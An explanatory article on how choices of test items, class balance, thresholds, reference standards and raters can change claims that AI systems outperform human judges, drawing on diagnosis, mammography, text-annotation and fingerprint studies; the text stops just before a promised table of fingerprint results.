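# How the choice of test items and raters changes claims that AI outperforms human judges

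## What does it mean for an AI to beat human judges?

Researchers compare an AI system with people by giving both the same cases and marking their answers against a key. They do this for tasks that are mostly judgment, such as reading a scan, matching two faces, telling a photograph from a generated image or naming a disease. Each case is called an item. Each person who answers is called a rater (or a reader, in radiology), and the raters' measured performance is the human baseline.

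The public usually hears only the headline gap between the AI's score and the humans'. In July 2025, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) relayed a claim that the tool was four times as accurate as doctors. In October 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the same system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The AI's best score barely changed, from about 85% to 83%, while the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%. Most of that rise seems to come from letting the doctors look things up. In the 2026 results, doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

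### The choices behind one headline

The tool, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explained in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* how they ran the earlier test. They had to decide which items to use, how many of each class to include, whose answer to treat as correct, which people to recruit, what those people could use, and what counted as success. Anyone who compares AI with humans makes the same decisions, whether or not they notice.

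Nori and colleagues tested the AI systems on 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, whose editors pick cases for difficulty and teaching value. The doctors worked only on cases from the newest 56. This difference probably didn't disadvantage the doctors, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. No patient in the series was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often the tool would find disease in a well person. Test-set curation consists of such decisions about which items to include, which to drop and in what proportions.

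The reference standard is the answer that scorers treat as correct, which here is the diagnosis in the journal. Two doctors may word the same disease differently, so a language model called o3 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as correct. Because o3 also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, in-house physicians regraded 56 of the tool's answers and 56 of the doctors' to check its grading. They disagreed with o3 on five answers, and in four of those they thought o3 was too strict.

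Some judgements can't be checked against a known answer, such as a diagnosis published in a journal. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which AI-written reviews of unpublished research did better than reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge and a group of former journal editors compared the reviews, so "better" in that study means that these judges preferred it.

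Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the answers to the cases are online. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected to these conditions and also thought 21 generalists too few for broad conclusions. The objection to the conditions looks stronger. The best of the 21 scored 41%, so a larger group of generalists under the same rules would have been very unlikely to match a system that scored 80%, whereas doctors with reference materials did come closer in 2026. Readers often lack the information to raise such an objection. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of the 49 that report a human baseline, only one states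 a time limit and only one states the screen resolution.

The score was the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis. That measure suits a question with hundreds of possible answers. But many comparisons in medicine, forensics and fake detection use yes-or-no questions, where a judge can make two different errors, saying yes when the answer is no or saying no when the answer is yes.

### Measures for a yes-or-no judgement

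Suppose a rater looks at 1,000 images, of which 100 are fakes. "Positive" means the thing the rater is looking for, here a fake. These counts are invented for illustration:

| | Fake (positive) | Real (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater answers "fake" | 80 | 90 |
| Rater answers "real" | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of positives, here fake images, that the rater flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of negatives, here real images, that the rater leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of real images that the rater flags (the remaining 10%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right (890 of 1,000, or 89%). Prevalence is the share of positives among all items (here 10%). Positive predictive value is the share of "fake" answers that are right (80 of 170, or 47%), so even this fairly good rater is wrong more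 than half the time when it calls an image fake.

Accuracy is the easiest of these numbers to report and to misread. A judge who called every image real would be 90% accurate, one point above the rater, but would find no fakes. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each uses only one column of the table. Adding more real images of the same kind doesn't in itself change either measure, though people may become less alert when fakes are rare. Accuracy and positive predictive value use both columns, so they change with the prevalence of fakes.

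A judge's threshold is how much evidence the judge requires before answering "positive". A rater who calls an image fake at the slightest oddity will have high sensitivity and low specificity, and a rater who demands proof will have the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

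### One point against a whole curve

Most AI systems for such tasks give each item a score, such as 0.83 for "probably fake". A researcher can set the threshold at any score, recount the four cells of the table each time, and plot the full ROC curve. A person who answers yes or no has already applied an unstated threshold, so their answers give only one table and one point on the ROC plot.

This gives the researcher a freedom that the rater never had. Imagine an AI system exactly as good as the rater above at telling fakes from real images, so that its curve passes through the rater's point. Depending on where the researcher cuts the scores, a typical curve of this kind would give:

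| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 80% | 90% | 89.0% |
| AI, low threshold | 87% | 84% | 84.3% |
| AI, same threshold as the rater | 80% | 90% | 89.0% |
| AI, high threshold | 68% | 95% | 92.3% |

A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing these results could announce that the AI finds more fakes than a human, or that it is more accurate than a human. Either statement would be true, even though the AI would be no better at the task. The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate items and freeze it before running the test. This applies even to a fair rule, such as matching the raters' specificity, because a threshold tuned on the test set also fits chance features of that set. If the frozen AI then has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the raters, someone has to decide how bad a missed fake is compared with a false alarm before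 calling either one better.

Averaging the results of several raters can bias a comparison in the AI's favor. Two equally skilled readers may differ in how readily they call a case positive. Suppose the strict reader has 71% sensitivity at 95% specificity, and the lenient reader has 97% sensitivity at 65% specificity. Their average is 84% sensitivity at 80% specificity, so an AI with 87% sensitivity at 80% specificity beats it. But the same AI might reach only 63% sensitivity at the strict reader's specificity and 94% at the lenient reader's, which makes it worse than both. This can happen because an ROC curve bulges upward, so the average of two points on it falls below the curve.

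Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argued that this error runs through medical AI research and consistently favours the machines. They cited a systematic review that found simple averages of this kind, or figures derived from them, in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people. They proposed fitting a summary curve through all the readers' points instead, a standard method for pooling studies of diagnostic tests. They applied it to a well-known skin-cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, in which the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve. The AI had an AUC of 0.94, while the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98). The 0.97 is less certain than its interval suggests, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' points off a printed figure and a summary curve extends to thresholds that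 few of the doctors used, but the direction of the bias is clear.

Raters can produce a full ROC curve if they grade their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Mammography is well suited to this, and *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) includes a radiologists' curve with an AUC of 0.934. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer accept scales with at least five levels, but warn against using a scale for a task where clinicians normally say present or absent, because the test then measures something they never do at work.

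Comparisons that don't use ROC plots can also set a curve for the AI against a single point for humans. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO in several configurations, which reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 of tests and visits per case, 81.9% at $4,735 and 85.5% at $7,184. For the doctors, they reported one average, 19.9% at $2,963. The accuracy gap is at least 60 points, so it hardly matters which configuration a headline quotes, but it would matter a great deal if the gap were three points.

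### Three claims that one score may have to carry

Even when the test and scoring are sound, a higher score for the AI shows only that it did better than these raters on these items. To extend that claim even to similar items and raters, a researcher has to account for chance in the selection of both. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer note that confidence intervals for pooled readers almost always account for the number of cases but not the number of readers.

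A bigger claim is that the AI would do better on the items people meet in real use. Whether it would depends on the case mix (the range and proportions of easy, hard, typical and unusual items) and on whether the raters had their usual tools. Nori and colleagues said they did not know whether the gains on hard cases would carry over to everyday conditions. Results on more ordinary cases can differ. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reported a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but did not match the experts. That study could support either "AI beats doctors" or "doctors beat AI", depending on which doctors the AI is compared with.

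The largest claim is that the AI is better at the job. A job includes tasks that the test left out, and its results also depend on what happens after the judgement. In medicine, for example, The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) credits AI with strong diagnosis but doctors with better weighing of treatment options. Some people still go from test scores to claims about the job. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in a leading medical journal that AI working alone would probably give better care in medicine's cognitive work than doctors would, whether or not the doctors used AI. The head of the American Medical Association replied that some of the studies they cited were only simulations. This doesn't show that Emanuel and Khosla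 are wrong, but it does show that evidence from patients is missing. 박 reported that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Why researchers curate at all

The choice of test items can favour either the AI or the human judges. A test made up of rare diseases from every branch of medicine puts a generalist at a disadvantage, because in practice that doctor would refer the patient to a specialist. Keeping only the items that current AI systems get wrong would favour the humans. Test builders may have good reasons for either selection and may not intend to favour one side.

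Researchers most often enrich a test set, giving it a far higher proportion of positive or difficult items than real use contains, because positives are rare. If six scans in 1,000 show cancer, a study that requires 100 cancers needs nearly 17,000 scans, and at a minute per scan each reader would spend about 280 hours on them. An enriched set might hold 100 cancers and 200 clear scans and take each reader five hours. Most reader studies, in which raters judge a fixed set of items outside their normal work, are possible because of this saving.

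Raters' time is limited even when every test item is a positive case. The doctors in the Microsoft study spent 11.8 minutes on each case and produced 764 diagnoses, which took about 150 hours. If all 21 doctors had diagnosed all 304 cases at that pace, it would have taken over 1,250 hours.

Researchers also need answers they can trust. A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but doctors mostly biopsy lumps that look suspicious. A test that includes only biopsied lumps therefore has reliable answers but an unusual mix of cases. To make the mix more typical, researchers have to accept less certain answers for some items.

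Finally, a test may be too easy to show differences in ability. Nori and colleagues turned to the journal's hard cases partly because AI systems scored so near the top of the older multiple-choice medical tests that the tests no longer distinguished between them. The team also held back the newest 56 cases and ran nothing on them until it had finalized its methods. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so a model could not have answered those from memory.

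## How does choosing items by difficulty change who wins?

By dropping or keeping items according to how hard they are, a researcher can turn a tie between an AI and a person into a clear win for either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both judge the same 100 items. Both get 60 right, only the AI gets another 15 right, only the human gets a different 15 right, and both miss the remaining 10. Each scores 75%. Every row below uses these same answers and changes only which items count:

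| Items that count | Number | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Without the 15 that only the human got right | 85 | 88% | 71% |
| Without 30 that both got right | 70 | 64% | 64% |
| Only those the human missed | 25 | 60% | 0% |
| Only those the AI missed | 25 | 0% | 60% |
| Only those the human got right | 75 | 80% | 100% |

A colleague could produce the second row honestly by dropping 15 items that seemed ambiguous and happened to be the 15 that only the human got right. If the colleague instead dropped nine items that only the human got right and three that only the AI got right, the AI would still lead by 82% to 75%.

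The gap between the scores is the number of items only the AI got right, minus the number only the human got right, divided by the total. Items that both got right or both missed cancel out, so dropping them can't change who leads, which is why the third row is still a tie. But dropping them can make an existing lead look bigger, because the same difference is divided by fewer items. An AI that led by 78% to 72% on all 100 items would lead by 69% to 60% if 30 items that both got right were dropped.

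A filter can change who leads only if it is more strongly correlated with one side's errors than with the other's, whatever the researcher's reason for using it. If the researcher reports how each side did on the dropped items, readers can check for this. Otherwise, they can still work out the best and worst case for each side.

### Scoring the answers that selected the items

Another problem with the last three rows of the table is that the researcher uses the same answers to select the items and to score them. The human scores 0% on the missed items only because the researcher picked those items for the human's wrong answers. People sometimes slip on items they would usually get right and guess correctly on items they would usually miss, so this method counts slips as lack of skill and lucky guesses as skill. If the same person judged the items again, their score would move back toward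 their usual level, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 items are so easy that no trained person misses them, and that every trained person has an even chance on each of the other 50. The human's 25 misses all come from the harder half. A fresh rater with the same skill would get about half of those 25 right, so the AI's lead on them would fall from 60 points to about 10. Fresh raters remove the part of the gap that comes from luck, but they don't undo the selection, because people still find these 25 items harder than the full 100.

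The same mistake is possible in tests without human raters. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of a model's score comes from having seen the test questions in training. The method ranks questions by internal signs that the model has seen them, then compares accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. If researchers measured accuracy on the same questions they used to fit the ranking, they would find a difference in accuracy even if the model had seen none of them. They can avoid this by measuring accuracy on questions they didn't use to fit the ranking.

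A real dataset shows how much selection can do. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, used about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label served as the correct answer, and the AI was a version of Claude from 2024:

| Items | Share of all items | Average person matches majority | AI matches majority |
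|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 100% | 89% |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 80% | 78% |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 60% | 61% |

If a researcher keeps only the items on which all five people agreed, the human score is 100% by construction, though a sixth person would presumably disagree with them now and then. Elangovan and colleagues mostly used a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and compares people with one another. On that measure, keeping only the unanimous items changed the winner. The AI scored slightly higher than people on all items (0.72 to 0.70) but much lower on the unanimous ones (0.83 to 1.00).

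Elangovan and colleagues concluded that a large share of disputed items can make AI falsely appear to match people. In their simulation, a labeller that answered at random could look as good as the humans when many items were disputed. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, even a random third answer must agree with one of them.

### Which side the common filters favor

Dropping items on which experts disagreed favored the humans in that dataset, because those experts were also the human baseline. When the baseline consists of other people, it is harder to predict which side benefits. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and gave the same texts to 13 language models. They used two of their own answers to sort the texts into clear and disputed, and compared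 the models with the third person, so that they didn't use the same answers for sorting and scoring. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, the models' agreement with the third person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on disputed ones. Crowd workers also disagreed with one another more on the disputed texts. Dropping those texts would therefore probably raise both sides' scores, especially for the side that did worse on them.

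Researchers can sometimes clarify the instructions instead of dropping disputed items. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague instructions for one of the studies, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another option is to keep the disputed items and use the experts' majority vote as the reference standard. If the same experts are also the human baseline, each expert helps decide which answers count as correct. If three experts answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while an AI that tossed a coin would match it 50% of the time. The experts score higher because each one differs from the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer. Scoring each expert only against the other experts removes this advantage. A majority vote can also understate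 the accuracy of a very good AI, which loses a point whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

The choice of raters matters too. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a language model rate 1,600 news summaries for four qualities. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of a panel of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of a panel of five crowd workers. One crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with those of the other four, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's ratings did. High agreement within a panel therefore doesn't show that its answers make a good reference standard, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know which panel was right.

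Researchers may also drop poor-quality inputs, such as blurred scans or heavily compressed videos. Dropping them probably usually favors the AI, because software trained on clean images can fail on degraded ones that people can still read. It could favor people if the software detects traces in noisy images that the eye can't see.

Keeping items that fooled people favors the AI. A researcher can do this without running a filter, for example by building a test from well-known misdiagnoses. The journal cases that Microsoft used are somewhat like this, since editors picked them for difficulty, presumably difficulty for doctors.

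Choosing test items that a model got wrong favors people, at least against that model. In experiments reported in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), test sets built this way were harder, but there were signs that they lowered the score of the model used to build them more than the scores of other models. People's lead could therefore be smaller against a model that makes different mistakes. The same bias could arise when an algorithm picks the pairs for a face-matching test.

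Keeping only items that some person solved, as the makers of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 did, also favors people, because it removes items that only the AI can solve. How much it favors them depends on how many people tried each item. If ten people attempt each puzzle and each has a one-in-ten chance of solving it, about 65% of the puzzles will be solved by at least one person. A researcher who kept only those puzzles could truthfully say that humans had solved every puzzle in the test, though a typical person would solve about a tenth of them.

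### Comparing scores from before and after a filter

Filtering test items causes another error when the human score comes from one version of a test and the AI score from another. Suppose a human and an AI each get 75 of 100 items right. Someone drops 30 items that both got right, tests the AI on the remaining 70 and quotes the human's old score. The human appears to lead by 75% to 64%, although both score 64% on the filtered test.

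In a real benchmark the shift can be larger. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 tests in which models answer questions about images. They dropped 9,465 items that models could often answer without seeing the image. They then dropped 4,954 as too easy because 12 models got them right more than 90% of the time on average. Finally, they dropped 1,569 that human reviewers confirmed were faulty, which left 7,262.

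The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). Some models lost much more than others, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 77.3 to 65.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 58.3 to 30.3. The average loss was about 33 points on expert knowledge and about 9 on visual logic.

Yuan and colleagues give no human score for the filtered set. The score from the original pool can't be used instead, because nobody knows how many points people would lose on the filtered items. The stable ranking doesn't settle this, since it included only model judges and people may find different items hard. People might lose little when the questions that don't need the image are removed, or the remaining questions might be hard for everyone. To find out, someone would have to test people on the same 7,262 items.

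### Faulty items among the hard ones

The best argument for filtering by difficulty is that the hardest items in a test are more likely to be faulty. If the answer key is wrong, good judges will tend to miss the item, and it will look hard.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot conversations. Each item was a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw. The judge had to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The team estimated each pair's difficulty from the judges' answers, then checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs by hand. They found 17 ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, mostly among the hardest.

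A small model trained on the easiest group of pairs scored more than twice as high as one trained on the hardest. Faulty labels on the hard pairs could explain the gap, but a small model might learn less from hard examples even if their labels were correct.

Tang and colleagues therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs. They acknowledged that these pairs are also the most useful for telling strong judges apart. In their study, however, putting the pairs back left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (a rank correlation of at least 0.997).

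The same cut could do more harm in a comparison with people. Tang and colleagues measured difficulty by the models' answers, so the cut removes the items that are hardest for models, including sound ones that people might get right. In *MMGist*, for example, all 12 models failed on 695 items of the original pool, and reviewers confirmed faults in 27.8% of them. Dropping all 695 would have removed about 190 faulty items and about 500 with no confirmed fault.

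Looking for faults only in items where the AI did badly also biases the result in its favor. Suppose a reviewer rechecks the 25 items the AI missed in the 100-item example and finds a faulty key in five of them, three that only the human "got right" and two that both missed. Dropping the five puts the AI ahead by 79% to 76%, while any items with faulty keys that only the human missed stay in the test. The reviewer can avoid this by rechecking all items, or a random sample, without knowing who got which ones right.

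### ChatGPT against crowd workers

A filter's effect on a result can be hard to work out afterwards. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared an early ChatGPT model with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average.

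Two trained political science students labelled each text to set the reference standard, and Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts where both agreed. The students agreed on about 79% of texts on average, so the accuracy figures left out roughly a fifth of the texts.

Dropping the disputed texts probably didn't create ChatGPT's lead. The lead tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less (a correlation of −0.37). If the same is true of individual texts, dropping the disputed ones made the lead smaller. But the correlation is modest, and a pattern across tasks may not hold for the texts within a task.

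Critics of this and similar studies also objected that many had not removed careless workers along the way, as an experienced employer of crowd workers would, and had judged workers individually, although employers normally combine several workers' labels. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to address these objections in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had 415 workers label 3,177 passages from scientific abstracts, with 20 labels per passage in each of two interfaces. They scored every passage against one biomedical expert's labels, so there was no agreement filter.

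GPT-4 scored 83.6%. Simple majority votes of the workers scored only 44% to 48%, but the best method of screening workers and combining their labels scored 81.5%. Better handling of the same kind of human labels cut GPT-4's lead from about 36 points to 2. The 81.5% figure somewhat favors the crowd, because it was the best of 48 combinations of interface, screening and aggregation, and no other came close to GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to 87.5%, which suggests that the workers were right on some passages GPT-4 got wrong.

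In *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) kept disputed tweets in their test and had an expert decide how to label them. GPT-4 did well at recognizing political tweets, but in a second task it found as few as 10% of the tweets that contained an "exemplar", depending on the instructions it was given. This limits how far GPT-4's labels can be trusted, but it doesn't show that crowd workers would have done better, because the study didn't test them.

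Newer models still compare well with crowd workers. In their 2026 study, Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowd workers the same instructions as the models. The models agreed with the three authors' own labels more than the crowd workers did, both in the studies where the authors mostly agreed with one another and in those where they often didn't.

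## How does balancing the classes change who wins?

Even a researcher who never drops a hard item can change the winner by choosing how many of the items are positive. Accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity, and prevalence decides how much each one counts:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Suppose a human has 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and an AI has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the items are positive, the human scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 84%, and the AI scores 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 87.5%. If 1% are positive, the human scores 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.7%, and the AI scores only 90%. The table adds the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of "yes" answers that are right:

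| Prevalence | Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Human PPV | AI PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 97% | 89% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 80% | 49% |
| 1% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 26% | 8% |

Which judge is more accurate switches at a prevalence of about 35%, although neither judge gets better or worse at the task. The human has the higher PPV at every prevalence, but both PPVs fall steeply as positives become rare. At 1% prevalence, about 12 of every 13 alarms from the AI are false.

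Changing the prevalence can change which side is more accurate only when one side has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity.

### Accuracy when positives are rare

The human's 97.7% is lower than the 99% a judge would score by always answering "no". Among 10,000 items with 100 positives, the human finds 70 positives and raises 198 false alarms, while the AI finds 85 and raises 990. Choosing the AI therefore means finding 15 more positives but raising 792 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing one positive is worse than about 53 false alarms. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms for a deadly cancer, but a university checking essays for AI-written text probably wouldn't, because each false alarm accuses an honest student.

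*Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) proposed scoring imaging tests by net benefit, which weighs false alarms against misses. In its usual form, net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the false positives scaled down by how much less a false alarm matters than a miss.

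Accuracy on a balanced test also weights misses against false alarms, though researchers rarely mention this. Ranking judges by their accuracy on a test where half the cases are positive gives the same order as ranking them at 1% prevalence and counting one miss as equal to 99 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for some diseases, but anyone who quotes "87.5% to 84%" as a guide to real use has adopted it.

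Balancing a test still has advantages. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) recommends equal numbers of the two classes in forensic experiments. In a 100-item test with 1% prevalence, the estimate of sensitivity would come from a single item. On a balanced test, a judge who always gives the same answer also scores only 50%, so researchers won't mistake that judge for an expert. They can then put the measured sensitivity and specificity into the formula with the real prevalence. But this correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity would be the same at the real prevalence, and for human judges they often aren't.

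### How people change their thresholds

An ambiguous shadow on a scan is fairly likely to be cancer if half the patients in the set have cancer, but probably harmless if only one in 200 does. It therefore makes sense for someone reading the scans to demand less evidence when positives are common. An AI system that scores each scan separately against a fixed threshold gives the same answer whatever else is in the set.

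This could reverse the result of the balanced test above. If the evidence in positive and negative items follows two bell curves of equal width, a standard simplification, the human with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity could lower their threshold and reach about 90% on both. That would beat the AI's 87.5% on the balanced test. Under the same assumption, the human was already better at telling positives from negatives, with an AUC of about 0.97 to the AI's 0.95, and the AI led on the balanced test only because its threshold suited that test better.

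*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared ordinary screening with an enriched test on the same mammograms, which came from 758 women at a Swedish hospital, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, two radiologists had read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. Three other radiologists repeated this procedure on the enriched set, then did so again at least six weeks later with advice from a commercial AI system. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

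| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) | Accuracy on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) | 80% |
| Study readers | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) | 74% |
| Study readers with AI advice | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) | 80% |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) | 82% |

The AI found more cancers than the original readers and fewer than the study readers. A headline writer could truthfully claim that it was more sensitive than radiologists or less sensitive, depending on which group they chose for the comparison.

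The team drew the cancers at random from those diagnosed within two years of the mammogram. It didn't deliberately include many that screening had missed, which would have made the original 61% sensitivity misleadingly low. The two-year window does include cancers that surfaced between screenings, some of which may have been invisible on the image, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that a one-year follow-up would give a higher sensitivity. But the study readers judged the same cancers, so the longer window can't explain why they found more. Neither can regression to the mean, because the team didn't use the original readings to select the cancers.

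Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their thresholds without realizing it. Nobody told the readers the proportion, although two of the three co-wrote the paper. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Under the bell-curve assumption, if lower thresholds alone had caused the drop in specificity, the readers would have found about 98% of the cancers, but they found 81%. Some cancers may have been impossible to see at any threshold. The study readers also lacked information that the original readers had, such as biopsy history and reported symptoms, and they knew that a false alarm wouldn't harm a patient.

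With AI advice, the readers moved toward the AI's own sensitivity and specificity. They changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Overall, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. Because the session with AI always came second, practice may account for some of the change.

These figures also show a real case where prevalence reverses the result. On the half-cancer set, the AI alone was more accurate than the original screening, by 82% to 80%. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 6.2 women in 1,000 had cancer. At that prevalence, the original screening would be more accurate, by 98% to 96%. However, the original screening included a discussion that the AI alone didn't have. Before that discussion, the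 two original readers had between them flagged 241 cancers and left 362 healthy women unflagged. The AI did slightly better on both counts, so it would be more accurate than them at any prevalence.

*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* also compared clinical and test conditions. Researchers inserted 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Either a lower threshold or closer attention could have reduced misses, and miss rates alone can't distinguish the two.

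### When AUC is protected from prevalence

If people only move their thresholds, their AUC should stay the same, because it covers every threshold. In Trueblood (2019), people classified images of blood cells, and changing the prevalence moved their thresholds but didn't change how well they could tell the two kinds of cell apart.

Chest X-ray studies also found a stable AUC, but the ratings behind it changed with prevalence. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed an experiment in which 14 readers rated their confidence that an abnormality was present, at five levels of prevalence. The original analysis had found no effect on AUC. The reanalysis showed that readers gave higher ratings when abnormalities were rarer. Ratings rose by similar amounts for images with and without the abnormality, so the two groups remained as well separated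 as before. But converting the ratings to yes-or-no answers at a fixed cutoff would produce more false alarms at low prevalence, the opposite of what Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found. So a researcher can't safely assume which way ratings will shift or use a formula to correct for it.

These results don't cover balanced tests either. In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) screened 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that had varied the prevalence of disease in medical images. Two were the chest X-ray experiment and its reanalysis, in which prevalence ranged from 2% to 28%. In the third, six radiologists looked for blood clots in 24 lung scans, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. This study was small, but it was the only one of the three to test a prevalence above 28%.

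Other researchers have changed what readers expect while keeping the images the same. In a study described in Health Imaging's *Radiology*, radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and most received different figures for how many abnormalities to expect. Their AUC didn't change significantly. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues used patients' clinical histories to change expectations. Radiologists who expected more disease reported more that wasn't there. Both results fit a change in the radiologists' threshold for reporting an abnormality. They also suggest that what the organizers tell raters can matter even when the items don't change.

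AUC offers less protection if a rater's threshold drifts during the test, which can happen to a human reader but not to a fixed algorithm. Suppose a reader slowly realizes that half the scans show cancer and begins to rate every scan as more suspicious. A harmless scan late in the session may then get a higher rating than a cancer near the start. Pooling all the ratings lowers the reader's AUC, even if the reader could tell cancers from harmless scans equally well throughout.

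Nor does AUC protect against a change in the kinds of positives and negatives. Imagine that some negative scans are clear and others contain harmless lumps that look like cancer. The AI has an AUC of 0.95 when the negatives are all clear scans and 0.70 when they are all lookalikes. The human has 0.90 and 0.80. The AUC on a mixed set is the average of these two values, weighted by the share of each type among the negatives:

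| Lookalikes among the negatives | AI's AUC | Human's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.890 |
| 50% | 0.825 | 0.850 |

The human overtakes the AI even though prevalence and threshold stay the same. This matters for enriched test sets because researchers seldom add only more positives of the usual kind. They may take large, obvious cancers from a specialist clinic, or choose negatives that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to order a biopsy.

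### Rare mismatches in faces and fingerprints

When people compare faces with identity documents, mismatches are rare. *You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on detecting fake IDs, roughly estimates that fewer than 1% of passengers present one. Even when the rarer type made up 20% of the pairs, participants made more errors on it, whether it was mismatches or matches.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, ran a similar experiment with 224 people, about half of them forensic science trainees and the rest untrained. Each person judged 100 pairs of fingerprints and learned after every answer whether it was right. For some people half the pairs matched, and for others 90 did. The accuracy figures below follow from the error rates:

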